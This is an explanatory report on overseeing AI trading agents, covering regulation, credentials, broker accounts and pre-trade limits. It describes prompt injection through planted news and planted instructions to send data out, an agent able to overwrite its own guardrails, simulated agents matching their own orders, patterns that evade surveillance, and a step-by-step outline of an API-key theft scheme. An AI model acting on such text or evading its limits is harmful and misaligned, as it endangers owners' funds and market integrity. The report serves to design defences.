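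The most detailed list comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report of 10 June, offers 12 practices to financial institutions of every kind. For agents, it suggests that firms:

- give each agent its own documented identifier and the fewest permissions it needs;
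- define which actions the agent may never take and which need a person's approval;
- require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, especially with customers' funds;
- keep agents away from payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment;
- record the agent's transactions, the tools it used and its intermediate steps;
- have a way to halt the agent or hand its work back to people by degrees.

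The FSB also suggests that firms check whether any approvers accept everything an agent recommends. If so, the approval may have become a formality.

None of these practices is compulsory. The FSB (2026) calls them a menu in its report and described them in its press release as neither an international standard nor a prescriptive approach. They are written for institutions, not for retail customers who connect an agent to a brokerage account.

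The FSB went further in the final version of 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report, the FSB now calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans. A firm can reasonably expect an employee to ask before doing something plainly unintended, but it must specify in advance when an agent has to ask.

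### Do existing rules already cover agents?

US regulators mostly hold that existing rules cover AI. Randich said that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI". The SEC has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" to match an executive order, but the legal standards have not changed, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. Large banks and dealers favour the same approach. Their trade body, GFMA (2026), urged the FSB in July to keep its practices principles-based and technology-neutral.

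This position is practical because a broker's gateway checks the order, and a $5,000 limit works equally well whether a person, a fixed-rule program or a language model chose the trade. A rule that applied only to "AI agents" would also lead to arguments over which programs qualify, and firms could avoid it by relabeling their programs. Knight and Citigroup had failed to build or maintain controls that regulators already expected of them, so neither case involved a gap in the law.

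The Bank of England insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient, according to Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, but it has moved away from this view. In late June, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking conference that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) based her case on the speed of AI progress. The length of software task that the latest models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and she suspected that the pace had since increased again.

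Breeden's main worry about trading is that many agents may react alike to the same news and all sell at once. No single firm's controls can prevent this, because each order could pass every check at its own broker while together they push the price down. The Bank of England is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. Exchanges already pause trading after sharp price moves, but the new controls would be aimed at the models. Breeden did not announce a rule. The Bank is still running simulations with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, Computer Weekly reported.

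There is little evidence of that danger so far, at least among retail agents. The money in Robinhood's agent accounts in July could move a small company's share price but not the market. The case for market-wide stops rests on what banks and funds may deploy later. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the FCA, said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that AI is evolving faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA would pay more attention to risks across the whole system.

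The existing rules are weaker on testing. RTS 6 requires a new test when a firm substantially updates an algorithm, which makes sense if the firm writes the code and knows when it changes. But an agent can change without such an update. The FSB's final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), notes that an agent's actions and capabilities can shift when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The June draft warned that AI suppliers may replace the underlying model without adequate notice, so a firm could be running a different model a month after passing its test. Supervisors could fix this without a new law by treating a change of model, tools or standing instructions as a substantial update.

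Rules on market manipulation have a similar difficulty. US fraud law generally requires proof that somebody acted knowingly or recklessly. An agent might find that placing large orders and cancelling them moves prices in its favour. Its owner may not have intended this, and the agent has no legal intent to prove. EU law handles this case better because its ban on manipulation also covers conduct that gives the market false signals, even without proof of intent. RTS 6 also requires firms to run automated surveillance for manipulation.

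Existing rules cover a single order at a US broker about as well when an agent places it as when a person does. They do much less to protect the owner's savings, because legislators and regulators wrote them to protect brokers and markets from customers, and assumed that customers would make their own decisions. A broker that follows every rule will still let an agent lose everything in a cash account, so an owner who wants a lower limit on losses has to arrange it.

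## How is an agent identified and its authority limited?

An owner can reduce the possible loss by choosing which credentials to give the agent before it places any order. A credential is whatever a broker, exchange or blockchain accepts as proof that a request is authorised, such as a password, token or private key.

If an agent logs in with its owner's brokerage password, the broker's records may not show which of them sent an order. Any restriction on the login also restricts the owner. To shut the agent out, the owner has to change the password, which also cuts off any other software that uses it.

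If an agent has its own credential, the broker can identify the agent's orders. The broker can also refuse a request from the agent that it would accept from the owner, and can cancel the agent's access without affecting anything else. An owner with two agents needs a credential for each, because canceling a shared credential would stop both.

### What an identity record should contain

A credential is only a string of characters, so someone has to record what it stands for. A useful record links six things.

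| Field | Example | Use after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The customer who deposited $5,000 | Shows who bears the loss and who may change the scope |
| Operator | The owner, or a company that hosts the agent | Shows who can switch the software off |
| Agent | "Dip buyer", with its own credential number | Separates its orders from those of other agents |
| Model | The exact version, not just the brand | Shows whether a new model preceded the failure |
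| Configuration | A fingerprint of the prompt, tools and settings | Shows whether anyone changed the instructions |
| Expiry | 31 December | Ends access that the owner has forgotten about |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the files, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.

A broker can verify who owns an outside agent but not which model runs it, because the broker's server receives only tool calls. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for its agents, states that the company does not control, supervise or audit outside agents. A broker that recorded the model version would therefore be relying on the operator's claim.

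A broker that supplies the agent can keep a better record. Robinhood tested its own agent on employees before release under its *AI Agent Agreement*, using a fixed model and logging the prompts, outputs, memory and actions. The agreement also covers "skill packs" from other companies, which can add tools, data sources or instructions. A new skill pack or a changed memory can alter the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same, so the configuration record has to include skill packs and memory.

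The best-known identity proposal for agents on blockchains is ERC-8004, a draft standard for Ethereum applications published in August 2025. It gives each agent a numbered entry in a public registry, with a link to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it. The entry grants no right to spend money. It can also be transferred, so a buyer could run a different model under the same entry. According to the draft, registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

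### What a credential should allow

The example agent only needs to buy $100 of one stock when its price falls, or make the equivalent swap from a crypto wallet. The table shows how little authority this requires. Limits on amounts are also part of the agent's scope, but they work as checks on each order.

| Scope item | What the example agent needs | At a broker or exchange | In a wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
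| Account | One account with $5,000 | Credential tied to a separate account or sub-account | Separate smart account |
| Reading and trading | Prices, its own balance, buying and cancelling | Separate read and trade permissions | No read control, since balances are public |
| Instruments | One stock or one pair of tokens | List of symbols, or no options approval | List of tokens |
| Venues | One broker or one decentralised exchange | Credential valid only there | List of contracts |
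| Leverage | None | Cash account, borrowing switched off | No lending or derivatives contracts on the list |
| Short selling | None | Reject sales larger than the holding | No borrowing of tokens |
| Transfers out | None | No withdrawal permission | No transfers or approvals to unlisted addresses |
| Duration | One month | Expiry date on the owner's consent | End time on the agent's key |
| Sub-agents | None | Refuse to issue further tokens | The agent's key cannot add other keys |

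### Tokens, API keys and sub-accounts

Brokers commonly give outside software access through OAuth 2.0, an internet standard adopted in 2012. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol also build on OAuth. The agent's program sends the owner to the broker's login page, where the owner logs in and agrees to a list of permissions. The broker then issues a token, which the program attaches to every request. The program never receives the password, and the broker's gateway can reject any request that the token does not cover.

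OAuth leaves two gaps for trading agents. It identifies the application, such as Claude Desktop, but not the particular agent or prompt running in it. A 2025 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, proposed that the owner's consent also name the agent. OAuth also lets each broker decide what a permission means, so a "trade" permission may cover every instrument in the account. An extension adopted in 2023 lets a token specify details such as an account, an action and an amount, but it helps only if the broker supports it.

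Access tokens often last an hour or less, but the program may hold a second token that renews them indefinitely. The owner's consent therefore needs its own end date, and so do any scheduled tasks. In Robinhood's employee test, a customer could set up an automation that ran as often as every minute and, with trade approvals off, kept trading until the customer paused or deleted it.

Crypto exchanges usually issue API keys, which are long-lived codes for use by software. The customer can often choose separate permissions for reading, trading and withdrawing. A thief with a key that can trade but not withdraw cannot send the coins away, but can still steal their value:

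1. The thief buys 1,000 units of an obscure token at one cent each.
2. The thief offers them for sale at $4 each, on a market with few other sellers.
3. The thief uses the stolen key to make the victim's account buy them all for $4,000.
4. The thief withdraws the $4,000 from their own account.

Thieves tried a version of this at the exchange Binance in March 2018, using API keys on accounts whose logins they had stolen. Binance blocked their withdrawals. Restricting the list of permitted instruments to heavily traded coins would make the scheme much harder, because the thief could not easily control the price.

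A customer's sub-account has its own balance and API keys. It limits how much money a key can give access to, provided the key cannot transfer funds between sub-accounts and the exchange does not count the customer's other balances as collateral.

If the broker offers no suitable permission, the owner can run a program between the agent and the broker. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes an open-source program that caps any sale at the number of shares held and rejects it if there are none, so the agent cannot open a short position. In the simulation by Yan and colleagues, an agent with false information about its holdings kept selling shares it no longer had. This check would have stopped those sales if it had used the broker's records of the agent's holdings.

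Such a program helps only if the agent cannot change it or connect to the broker directly. Wang and Saxena found an open-source trading agent, OpenProphet, whose guardrails are all in one object that the agent can overwrite with a single call. They scored 26 systems for options trading, including eight run by brokers, and found that only three fully enforced "least privilege", the principle of granting no more authority than the task requires. Robinhood was the only broker among the three, and the standard was fairly low, since a dedicated account could satisfy it. TradeStation, another US broker, states that its connector never narrows the permissions of the customer's account.

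### Smart accounts, session keys and signing services

An ordinary Ethereum address has a single private key with full power over the funds, so the key's authority can't be limited. A smart account is a contract account whose code determines which signatures are valid and for which actions.

The main standard for smart accounts is ERC-4337, proposed in 2021. It required no change to Ethereum itself, and wallets have used its shared contract since March 2023. A request passes through four steps:

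1. The agent's program writes and signs a "user operation", which names the account, the action and the fees.
2. A service called a bundler puts the operation into a normal transaction and sends it to the shared contract, known as the EntryPoint.
3. The EntryPoint asks the smart account to validate the operation. The account's code checks the signature and can set start and end times for its validity.
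4. If the operation is valid, the EntryPoint passes it to the account, which carries out the action.

Under ERC-4337, the account's code sets the rules for accepting a signature, which makes session keys possible. A session key is an extra key that the account accepts only for certain actions and, usually, for a limited time. The owner keeps the main key on a separate device and registers a session key for the agent, together with the permitted contracts and functions, a spending cap and an end time.

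These rules need to be detailed. Suppose a session key can call only the swap function of one exchange and can spend at most 100 dollar-pegged tokens a day. A swap function often lets the caller choose the address that receives the bought tokens, so a manipulated agent could send them to an attacker without breaking either rule. It could also buy a worthless token created by the attacker. The account therefore has to check the recipient, both tokens and the minimum amount to be received. It should also count a token approval against the spending cap, even though no tokens move when the agent signs it.

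Ethereum adopted a related standard, EIP-7702, in its May 2025 upgrade. It lets an ordinary address use smart-account code, so an owner can add session keys without moving funds to a new address. But the original private key keeps its full power, so if it is in a file the agent can read, the agent can bypass the session key's limits. ERC-7715, published as a draft in 2024, would give applications a common way to ask a wallet for limited permissions. A standard can be in use while still a draft, as ERC-4337 was when its contract went live.

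A signing service provides similar controls without a smart account. Companies such as Fireblocks and Turnkey hold the private key in protected systems and check each request against the customer's policy before signing. The policy can restrict the destination, amount and function called. The blockchain does not enforce these rules as it would a smart account's, so anyone who obtains the key can ignore them.

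The service must also be able to decode what it signs. A transaction to a trading contract contains encoded instructions, and a service that cannot decode them can check only the address and the amount of native currency sent. Some signed messages authorise a later token transfer without being transactions themselves. A policy that inspects only transactions would miss these messages, so the service should refuse to sign any type of message it does not recognise.

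### Delegation to sub-agents

A trading agent may divide its work among other agents, for example by having one read the news and another place orders. If it shares its own brokerage token with both, the news reader can also trade, and the broker's records show a single agent. The news reader needs at most a read-only token.

OAuth token exchange, an extension the IETF adopted in 2020, lets an agent pass on authority by presenting its token and receiving another for a sub-agent. The new token can name both the customer and the program acting for them, and it can list the programs that acted earlier in the chain. Under the standard, that list is for information only, and the server that issues the new token decides how much authority it carries. A broker that wants sub-agents to have less authority than their parent must program that rule itself.

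Limits also need to apply to an agent and its sub-agents combined. If an agent may spend $500 a day and can create five sub-agents with the same allowance, the five can together spend $2,500. Their orders should count against the parent's $500, and cancelling the parent's credential should cancel theirs. On Ethereum, ERC-7710, another 2024 draft, describes a common interface for delegating a smart account's powers. The simplest choice for a retail owner is to forbid sub-agents from trading.

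### Robinhood's dedicated account

Robinhood keeps the agent's money apart from the owner's other investments in an Agentic account. The owner opens this individual brokerage account when connecting an agent, and funds it separately. The agent can trade only in this account. Finder, a financial comparison site, reports that about 200,000 customers had opened one by Robinhood's September event.

The agent can read far more than it can trade. According to Robinhood, a connected agent can see all the customer's accounts, including account numbers, positions, balances, order history and watchlists. An owner who deposits $1,000 for an agent may also be showing it a $200,000 retirement portfolio. Once the data reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply. An attacker could also plant an instruction telling the agent to send the data elsewhere, if the agent has an e-mail or web tool.

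Some tasks need wide access, such as checking whether the customer's whole portfolio depends too heavily on one industry, but buying $100 of a stock after a fall does not. Robinhood's agentic credit card, launched on the same day as its trading product, gives the agent narrower access. By default, the agent can use one virtual card and sees no other account information. The trading product could also offer customers the option of narrower access.

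During 2026, Robinhood expanded the range of instruments agents could trade. Under an early version of its *Trading with your agent* page, agents could place only "long equities orders", meaning they could buy shares and sell those they held. The page listed ten functions, but only the two for placing and cancelling share orders changed anything. None withdrew money. When Robinhood later added crypto to shares and options, Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* quoted the company as saying that agents could still trade "using only the funds you deposit".

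Robinhood's official descriptions of options trading have not agreed. When Wang and Saxena compared them, the support page described only long options, meaning options that the agent buys. The description of the order function, which the agent reads, offered three more kinds of trade:

- **Covered calls:** the agent sells someone the right to buy shares that the account already holds.
- **Cash-secured puts:** the agent sells someone the right to sell shares to the account, which sets aside the cash to pay for them.
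- **Spreads:** the agent sells one option and buys another that limits the loss.

According to Finder's report after the September release, newer documentation allows agents to place long orders in shares, options and crypto. It does not allow multi-part options orders, such as spreads, and agents cannot transfer, stake or lend crypto. The risk notice on Robinhood's current product page still mentions multi-part options strategies, but this is a general warning and does not show that agents can use them.

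It is also unclear whether agents can borrow on margin. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood does not offer them margin borrowing, but the agreement for the employee test allows for an Agentic account opened as a margin account and includes a warning that losses can exceed the initial investment. Both may be accurate, because a Robinhood margin account lets customers trade with the proceeds of a sale before it settles, and eligible customers have to turn on borrowing separately. The agreement is also a pre-release document for staff, so the public terms may differ.

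The gateway's code determines what an agent can do, whichever page is right. An owner can test the code without risking money by asking the agent to simulate an order with Robinhood's function for reviewing orders without placing them. The owner can also choose an account with fewer trading permissions. Robinhood's *Options investing* explains that cash accounts do not support Level 3, the approval level that permits spreads, and that customers can remove options trading from an account.

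Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers give each agent its own options approval level, since it would otherwise trade under its owner's. They also recommend that selling uncovered options require a separate approval that no tool call can grant. These are sensible defaults because an experienced customer may want to sell options personally without letting an untested agent do so.

### Does a dedicated account cap the loss?

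Finder says that with a dedicated account "a mistake can't drain your main portfolio". That may be false if the account allows borrowing or certain options positions, because losses can then exceed the deposit. The table lists possible losses on a $5,000 deposit, including losses from some kinds of position that Robinhood's agents can't currently open.

| Position | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
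| $5,000 of shares, no borrowing | The shares become worthless | $5,000 |
| Options bought for $5,000 | They expire worthless | $5,000 |
| One cash-secured put at $48, sold for $120 | The shares become worthless | $4,680 |
| $10,000 of shares, half of it borrowed | The shares fall 60% overnight | $6,000 |
| Ten put spreads | The price falls after the options expire | $7,000 |
| One uncovered call at $50, sold for $150 | The share rises to $120 | $6,850, and more if it keeps rising |

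Traders call put spreads "defined-risk" positions. Suppose the agent sells ten puts with a strike price of $48 and buys ten with a strike price of $45, receiving a net $1 per share. Each option covers 100 shares, so the maximum loss appears to be the $3 gap minus the $1 received, on 1,000 shares, or $2,000.

On Friday the options expire with the share at $46. The $45 puts are worthless, but the holders of the $48 puts exercise them, and the account has to buy 1,000 shares for $48,000. It holds only $6,000, so it owes the broker $42,000. After bad news over the weekend, the share opens at $40 on Monday, and the shares are worth $8,000 less than the account paid. Subtracting the $1,000 received for the spreads leaves a loss of $7,000, which uses up the deposit and leaves the owner owing $2,000. Brokers often close such positions before they expire to prevent this, but an owner can't count on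 it.

US brokers' agreements typically let them cover a debt in one account from the customer's other accounts at the firm, so a debt in the agent's account can also reduce the owner's main portfolio. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that the cap on an agent account include margin, and that the account never draw buying power from the owner's main account. Automatic deposits also weaken the cap. An owner who adds $500 every week has put $26,000 at risk within a year, even if the account never holds more than $500.

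A separate smart account usually caps losses more firmly, although the agent can still lose the account's whole balance. Crypto lending contracts generally require collateral worth more than the loan and can take only what the account has posted, so they cannot collect any shortfall from the owner.

### What identity cannot show

A valid credential shows where an order came from, but not whether the order makes sense. In the earlier example, a planted article led an agent to leave out the option that limited its loss. That order would still have come from the right agent, running the right model, with an unexpired credential. If the account was approved for uncovered options, the order would also have been within scope.

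News sources can be identified too. Wang and Saxena recommend digitally signed news feeds, which would stop a stranger from passing off a story as a news agency's. But a signature does not make a story correct, and even a true statement can mislead an agent. For example, protective options usually expire worthless, and an article that accurately says this can still lead an agent to drop one.

Limiting an agent's credentials does not stop it from misleading another agent. A sub-agent that can only read news cannot place an order, but if it reads a planted story and passes on a false analysis, the agent with trading rights may trade on that analysis.

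## Which limits are checked before an order or transfer goes out?

An agent with permission to buy one stock can still buy too much of it, pay a bad price or repeat the purchase 40 times. A pre-trade limit is a rule that stops any order outside a set bound from reaching the market. Transfers of money or tokens need similar limits.

### The limits and their formulas

In the table, equity means the value of the account's cash and positions minus any debt. The reference price is a recent market price from a source the agent cannot alter.

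| Limit | Reject the request if | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Order size | Quantity × price exceeds the cap | A misread amount or unit, such as 100 shares instead of $100 worth |
| Price band | The gap between the order price and the reference price, divided by the reference price, exceeds a set percentage | A misplaced decimal point, or a false or old price |
| Total exposure | Positions + open orders that would add to them + this order exceed the cap | A runaway loop, or small orders that add up |
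| Concentration | The same sum for one stock, divided by equity, exceeds a set percentage | False news that draws most of the money into one stock |
| Leverage | Total exposure ÷ equity exceeds a set ratio | Unintended borrowing, for example after a false record of holdings |
| Order rate | Orders in the last minute, including this one, exceed the cap | A runaway loop |
| Duplicate orders | A recent order has the same order number, or the same stock, direction, quantity and price | A repeat after a lost reply |
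| Daily loss | Equity at the start of the day + deposits − withdrawals − equity now exceeds the cap | Many small losses that no other limit catches |
| Maximum loss | The most that the order and existing positions can lose under their contract terms exceeds the cap | A missing protective option |
| Transfer amount | This transfer + others in the last 24 hours exceed the cap | A misread request, or stolen credentials |
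| Transfer destination | The address or bank account is not on the owner's list | Stolen credentials, or a planted instruction |

A market order has no set price, so the program that checks it has to assume one. It can assume the best offer plus, say, 2%, and send a limit order at that price so that the order can't fill at a higher one.

An open order to sell shares may never fill, so it should not reduce total exposure until it does. Short positions count toward the total at their full value. If Knight had subtracted its short positions from its purchases, its exposure would have appeared to be $350 million instead of about $6.65 billion.

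Leverage can also make a position look smaller than it is. A crypto position worth $10,000 may need only $1,000 of the owner's money as collateral. The Agentic Trading platform (not the survey of the same name by Xia and colleagues) applies its position caps to the full $10,000. Its *Risk Controls* documentation explains that a 5% fall costs the owner $500 however much collateral they have posted.

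A limit on each stock doesn't prevent an account from holding too much in stocks that rise and fall together. Xia and colleagues give 10% of the portfolio as an example limit for a single stock, but five chip makers at 10% each would still put half the account into one industry. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The agent's software limits the total capital in related contracts on the same event. A stock investor could set a similar limit for each industry.

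Large firms often add a limit on value at risk. A one-day value at risk of $1,000 at 99% confidence means the firm expects the account to lose more than $1,000 on only one day in 100. The figure doesn't limit how much the account could lose on that day.

A dollar cap on token transfers depends on a price that may be unreliable, as with the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away. A cap of 1% of the agent's holdings per transfer would have stopped that mistake without using a price.

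### A $50,000 account

Suppose an owner gives an agent a $50,000 account that cannot borrow, with four limits: $2,500 per order, 10 orders a minute, $40,000 of total exposure and $1,000 of daily losses. A software fault then makes the agent buy shares in a loop.

Each order is for $2,500, so the order cap allows all of them. The agent can place 10 orders a minute, which buys $25,000 of shares. The exposure cap stops it after 16 orders, during the second minute. Without that cap, the agent would spend the whole $50,000 in two minutes.

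The agent now holds $40,000 of shares. Bad news comes out overnight, and the shares open 10% lower, with no trades at the prices in between. Traders call this a gap. The account loses $4,000, four times the $1,000 daily limit. The daily-loss limit could not have prevented this, because the loss had already happened by the time there was a new price to check. A daily-loss limit triggers a response, such as refusing every order that adds risk, but it does not bound the loss. To keep the loss from a 10% gap within $1,000, the owner would have to set the exposure cap at $10,000.

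After the fall the shares are worth $36,000, so the exposure cap would let the agent buy another $4,000 of them, but the daily-loss limit blocks those purchases.

A daily-loss limit works better against slow losses. Say the same account trades crypto, which the agent can resell immediately, and the loop now alternates between buying and selling. It makes five round trips a minute and loses 0.1% of $2,500 on each, or $12.50 a minute. No order is too large, and exposure never goes above $2,500. The daily-loss limit stops the agent after 80 minutes, when losses reach $1,000. Without it, the loss would reach $18,000 in 24 hours.

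Because the loss limit resets each day, an agent could still lose about $1,000 a day, or $20,000 over 20 trading days. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* and the agents on Agentic Trading therefore also have a limit on drawdown, the percentage fall from the account's highest value. Agentic Trading's default is 15%, so an agent whose account peaked at $50,000 would stop opening positions once the account had fallen by $7,500.

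Limits on position size and borrowing can prevent all-in bets and debt, but they cannot prevent a series of bad trades. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Its software let each agent put at most 15% of its account value into one market, checked that the agent could pay for every trade including fees, and ruled out borrowing and transfers. After 57 days, all six had lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their capital.

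### Checking and reserving in one step

A program that enforces the limits should handle each order in this sequence:

1. Read the positions, open orders and cash from the broker's own records.
2. Add the proposed order, as if it had filled at the worst price it permits.
3. Test the result against every limit.
4. If the order passes, reserve the capacity by recording how much of each limit it uses up.
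5. Send the order, or return a rejection that names the broken limit.

Steps 1 to 4 must run as a single operation that no other order can interrupt. Suppose the $50,000 account has $38,000 of exposure, and two sub-agents each ask to buy $2,000 of shares at the same moment. If the program reads $38,000 for both before it records either order, it calculates a total of $40,000 for each and passes both, leaving the account with $42,000 of exposure. If the program reserves the first $2,000 before it checks the second order, it calculates a total of $42,000 for the second and rejects it.

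Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this error on budgets for language-model usage. When several agents drew on a shared budget without locking it between the check and the deduction, they overspent in all 30 trials. Khan also tried three safer designs, including an ordinary counter with a lock, and none overspent in any of 30 trials. The experiment involved no trading, but a shared exposure cap presents the same programming problem. With a single agent, a four-line counter did as well as Khan's more elaborate software. A single trading agent may still need the lock if its model can send several tool calls at once.

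The program also has to decide when to release a reservation. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that, before an action starts, reserves the most that action could use. If the action definitely never began, the software releases the whole amount. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the full amount as used.

The same rule applies when a connection is lost. If the broker's reply to a $2,000 order never arrives, the program should keep the $2,000 reserved until the broker's records show what happened. It should also keep the money reserved after asking to cancel, because the order may fill before the cancellation arrives. To resend an order safely, the program can reuse the original order's number, since many brokers reject an order with a number they have already received. The program should generate the number itself, because a model might generate a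 new one when it retries.

Reservations work only if every order passes through the same check. Agentic Trading checks each agent separately, and its documentation warns that two agents that each put 10% of a customer's equity into bitcoin add up to 20%. The platform leaves the customer to keep track of that total. An owner with agents at two brokers has the same problem, because neither broker has the other's records. The simplest solution is to divide the allowance in advance, for example by giving each of two agents a $20,000 exposure cap instead of a shared $40,000 cap.

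### Missing and old data

Every limit depends on its input data. Citigroup's warning about the value of the basket, for example, failed because a price feed was missing. If a price, balance or position is missing or too old, the program should reject any order that adds risk. The program in *Beyond Forecasting* rejects orders that rely on out-of-date market data.

These rejections may make the agent miss a good trade during an outage, but the possible loss from trading on a wrong price or balance is usually much larger. The acceptable age of the data depends on the agent. One that trades all day may need prices from the last few seconds, while one that buys $100 of shares a week could use a price from a minute ago.

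Cancellations and risk-reducing orders should still go through during an outage, so that the owner can close the agent's positions. They should also be exempt from the caps on order size, exposure and daily loss. Otherwise the size cap might stop an owner from selling $40,000 of shares in one order, and the loss cap might stop them from selling at all after heavy losses that morning.

The program has to check for itself whether an order reduces risk. If the account holds 100 shares, selling 50 reduces risk, but selling 150 closes the position and opens a short position of 50 shares. Two open orders to sell 100 shares each can also leave the account short, so the program should subtract open sell orders from the holding before it accepts another. If it can't find out the holding, it can't confirm that any sale reduces risk, so it should let only cancellations through unless the broker can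 cap the sale at the number of shares in the account.

Some cancellations add risk. A stop order tells the broker to sell if the price falls to a set level, so cancelling it removes the owner's protection. The program should treat that cancellation like a new purchase.

### Maximum loss on options

An order-size cap is a poor limit for an agent that sells options, because an option's price does not show how much the seller can lose. In Wang and Saxena's example, a planted article led an agent to drop the $95 put that protected its sold $100 put. The agent received a net $1 per share, and each contract covered 100 shares.

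| Order | Maximum loss per contract | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Put spread | (100 − 95 − 1) × 100 | $400 |
| The same order without the bought put | (100 − 1) × 100 | $9,900 |
| Uncovered call | No formula, since a share price has no ceiling | Unbounded |

The first two orders each bring in about $100 for one contract, so a cap of $2,500 on the price of the order would let both through. A cap on the number of contracts would not distinguish them either. (Wang and Saxena keep the $1 credit in both cases for simplicity. An agent that left out the bought put would also save its cost, so the real maximum would be slightly below $9,900.)

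A $2,500 cap on the maximum loss would allow the spread and block the uncovered put. The program must calculate the maximum loss from the options in the order. If it relied on a figure from the agent or a tool, an attacker could falsify that figure without having to persuade the model of anything.

Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the maximum loss for the whole order and for each leg (each option in the order). The $400 figure is correct only while the account holds both options. If the sold put fills and the bought put does not, the account holds the $9,900 position. The same happens if the agent later sells the protective put and leaves the sold put open.

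Taken literally, the recommendation would ban the spread as well, since its sold leg alone could lose more than $2,500. A more practical rule would allow the spread, but if any leg alone could lose more than the cap, the broker would accept only a combined order in which both legs fill together. One open-source agent that Wang and Saxena examined, alpaca-options-agent, already sends its spreads this way. If a broker does not offer combined orders, the agent could buy the protective put first.

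The program must recalculate the maximum loss whenever the agent closes a leg. Selling the protective put raises the maximum loss from $400 to $9,900, so it does not qualify as a risk-reducing order, even though the account owns the put. The program also needs a rule for expiry, because the maximum loss is no longer $400 if the spread leaves the account with shares over a weekend.

### What limits cost: TradeGauntlet

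Limits can also block legitimate orders. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simulated market with two Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They ran 1,680 sessions of 12 simulated minutes each. Once a minute, the model received the order book and replied with orders. In some sessions the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In others it had to act as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the difference between the two prices.

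The researchers compared sessions with no order checks, with checks on each order, and with both those checks and a cap on the total size of the agent's open orders on each side of the market. The checks on each order would reject one order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. The cap closes this loophole because it counts the open orders together.

Surveillance rules in the simulator raised an alert when an agent's orders resembled certain kinds of manipulation. Every alert in the sessions with language models was for a self-match, in which the agent's new order traded with its own waiting order. Such a trade changes nobody's holdings but adds to the reported volume, which can mislead other traders.

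Without order checks, Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. With a one-sentence reminder about conduct added to its prompt, it did so in 2 of 30. With the checks on, neither model matched its own orders, because the software rejected any order that would have caused a self-match, including 16 from Sonnet.

The checks also reduced the amount of useful trading. Sonnet's two-sided fills, the quantity it both bought and sold, fell by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a rule against having orders waiting at more than two prices on one side and only 9 exceeded the cap on the total, so the cap contributed little to the drop. When Haiku only had to buy, though, the cap reduced the share of the order it completed by 5 percentage points. An owner who records why each order was rejected can find a rule that blocks many orders and decide whether the agent needs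 it.

Automated searches for weaknesses also found order patterns that could evade the surveillance rules. The percentages may not carry over to a real market, since the simulator had one account and one instrument, and both models came from the same company. The loophole for split orders does exist in real markets wherever each order is checked separately, because every order can be under the limit while their total exceeds it.

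### Do order-size caps reject too much?

Agentic Trading no longer caps the size of an order or the number of orders per hour. The reasons given in its documentation are that these limits reflected trading style rather than solvency, that they rejected legitimate trades, and that an order cannot take the account past its exposure cap anyway. The platform's agents also run on a fixed schedule and can place at most 50 orders a day by default.

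Removing the order cap lets a mistake reach the agent's maximum holding faster, although the developers are right that it does not raise that maximum. In the $50,000 account, a single wrong order could use the entire $40,000 allowance before anyone noticed. The earlier mistake of buying 100 shares instead of $100 worth would cost $4,890, which is well within the exposure cap but almost twice the order cap. A very large order also tends to have more slippage.

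The schedule is a reasonable substitute for an hourly cap if the agent can act only when the platform starts it. An agent that connects directly to a broker can send orders whenever its model produces a tool call, so its owner needs to cap the rate.

Many false rejections happen because a cap is too close to the agent's normal order size or also blocks sales. If an agent should buy $100 of shares at a time, a $500 cap would stop the $4,890 mistake and almost never reject a legitimate order. The developers' argument is stronger for an agent that chooses its own trade sizes, because no dollar limit separates its mistakes from its unusual decisions, but a loose order cap is still better than none.

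### Where each limit can run

Each place where a limit can run has different information, so the owner cannot simply put every limit in the most secure one.

| Place | Information available | Who can switch the limit off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | The owner's instructions, what the agent read, and its own orders | The owner, and the agent if it can edit the code |
| Tool server | Every call sent through it, but not orders sent another way | Whoever runs the server, which may be the broker or the owner |
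| Broker | All orders, positions, cash and debt in the account, but not the instructions to the agent | The broker, or the owner for optional settings |
| Exchange | Orders sent to that exchange, usually without the customer's balance | The exchange |
| Signing service | Transactions that use its key, if it can decode them | Whoever can edit the signing policy |
| Smart contract | The transaction and the balances on its blockchain | Whoever can change its settings or code, or nobody if both are permanent |

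A check that compares an order with the owner's instructions has to run in the agent's code or the tool server. The broker is the best place for limits on exposure and maximum loss, since its records also include trades the owner makes personally. An owner who wants tighter limits than those the law requires the broker to apply can set them through the broker, if it allows this, or on a tool server that the agent cannot change or bypass.

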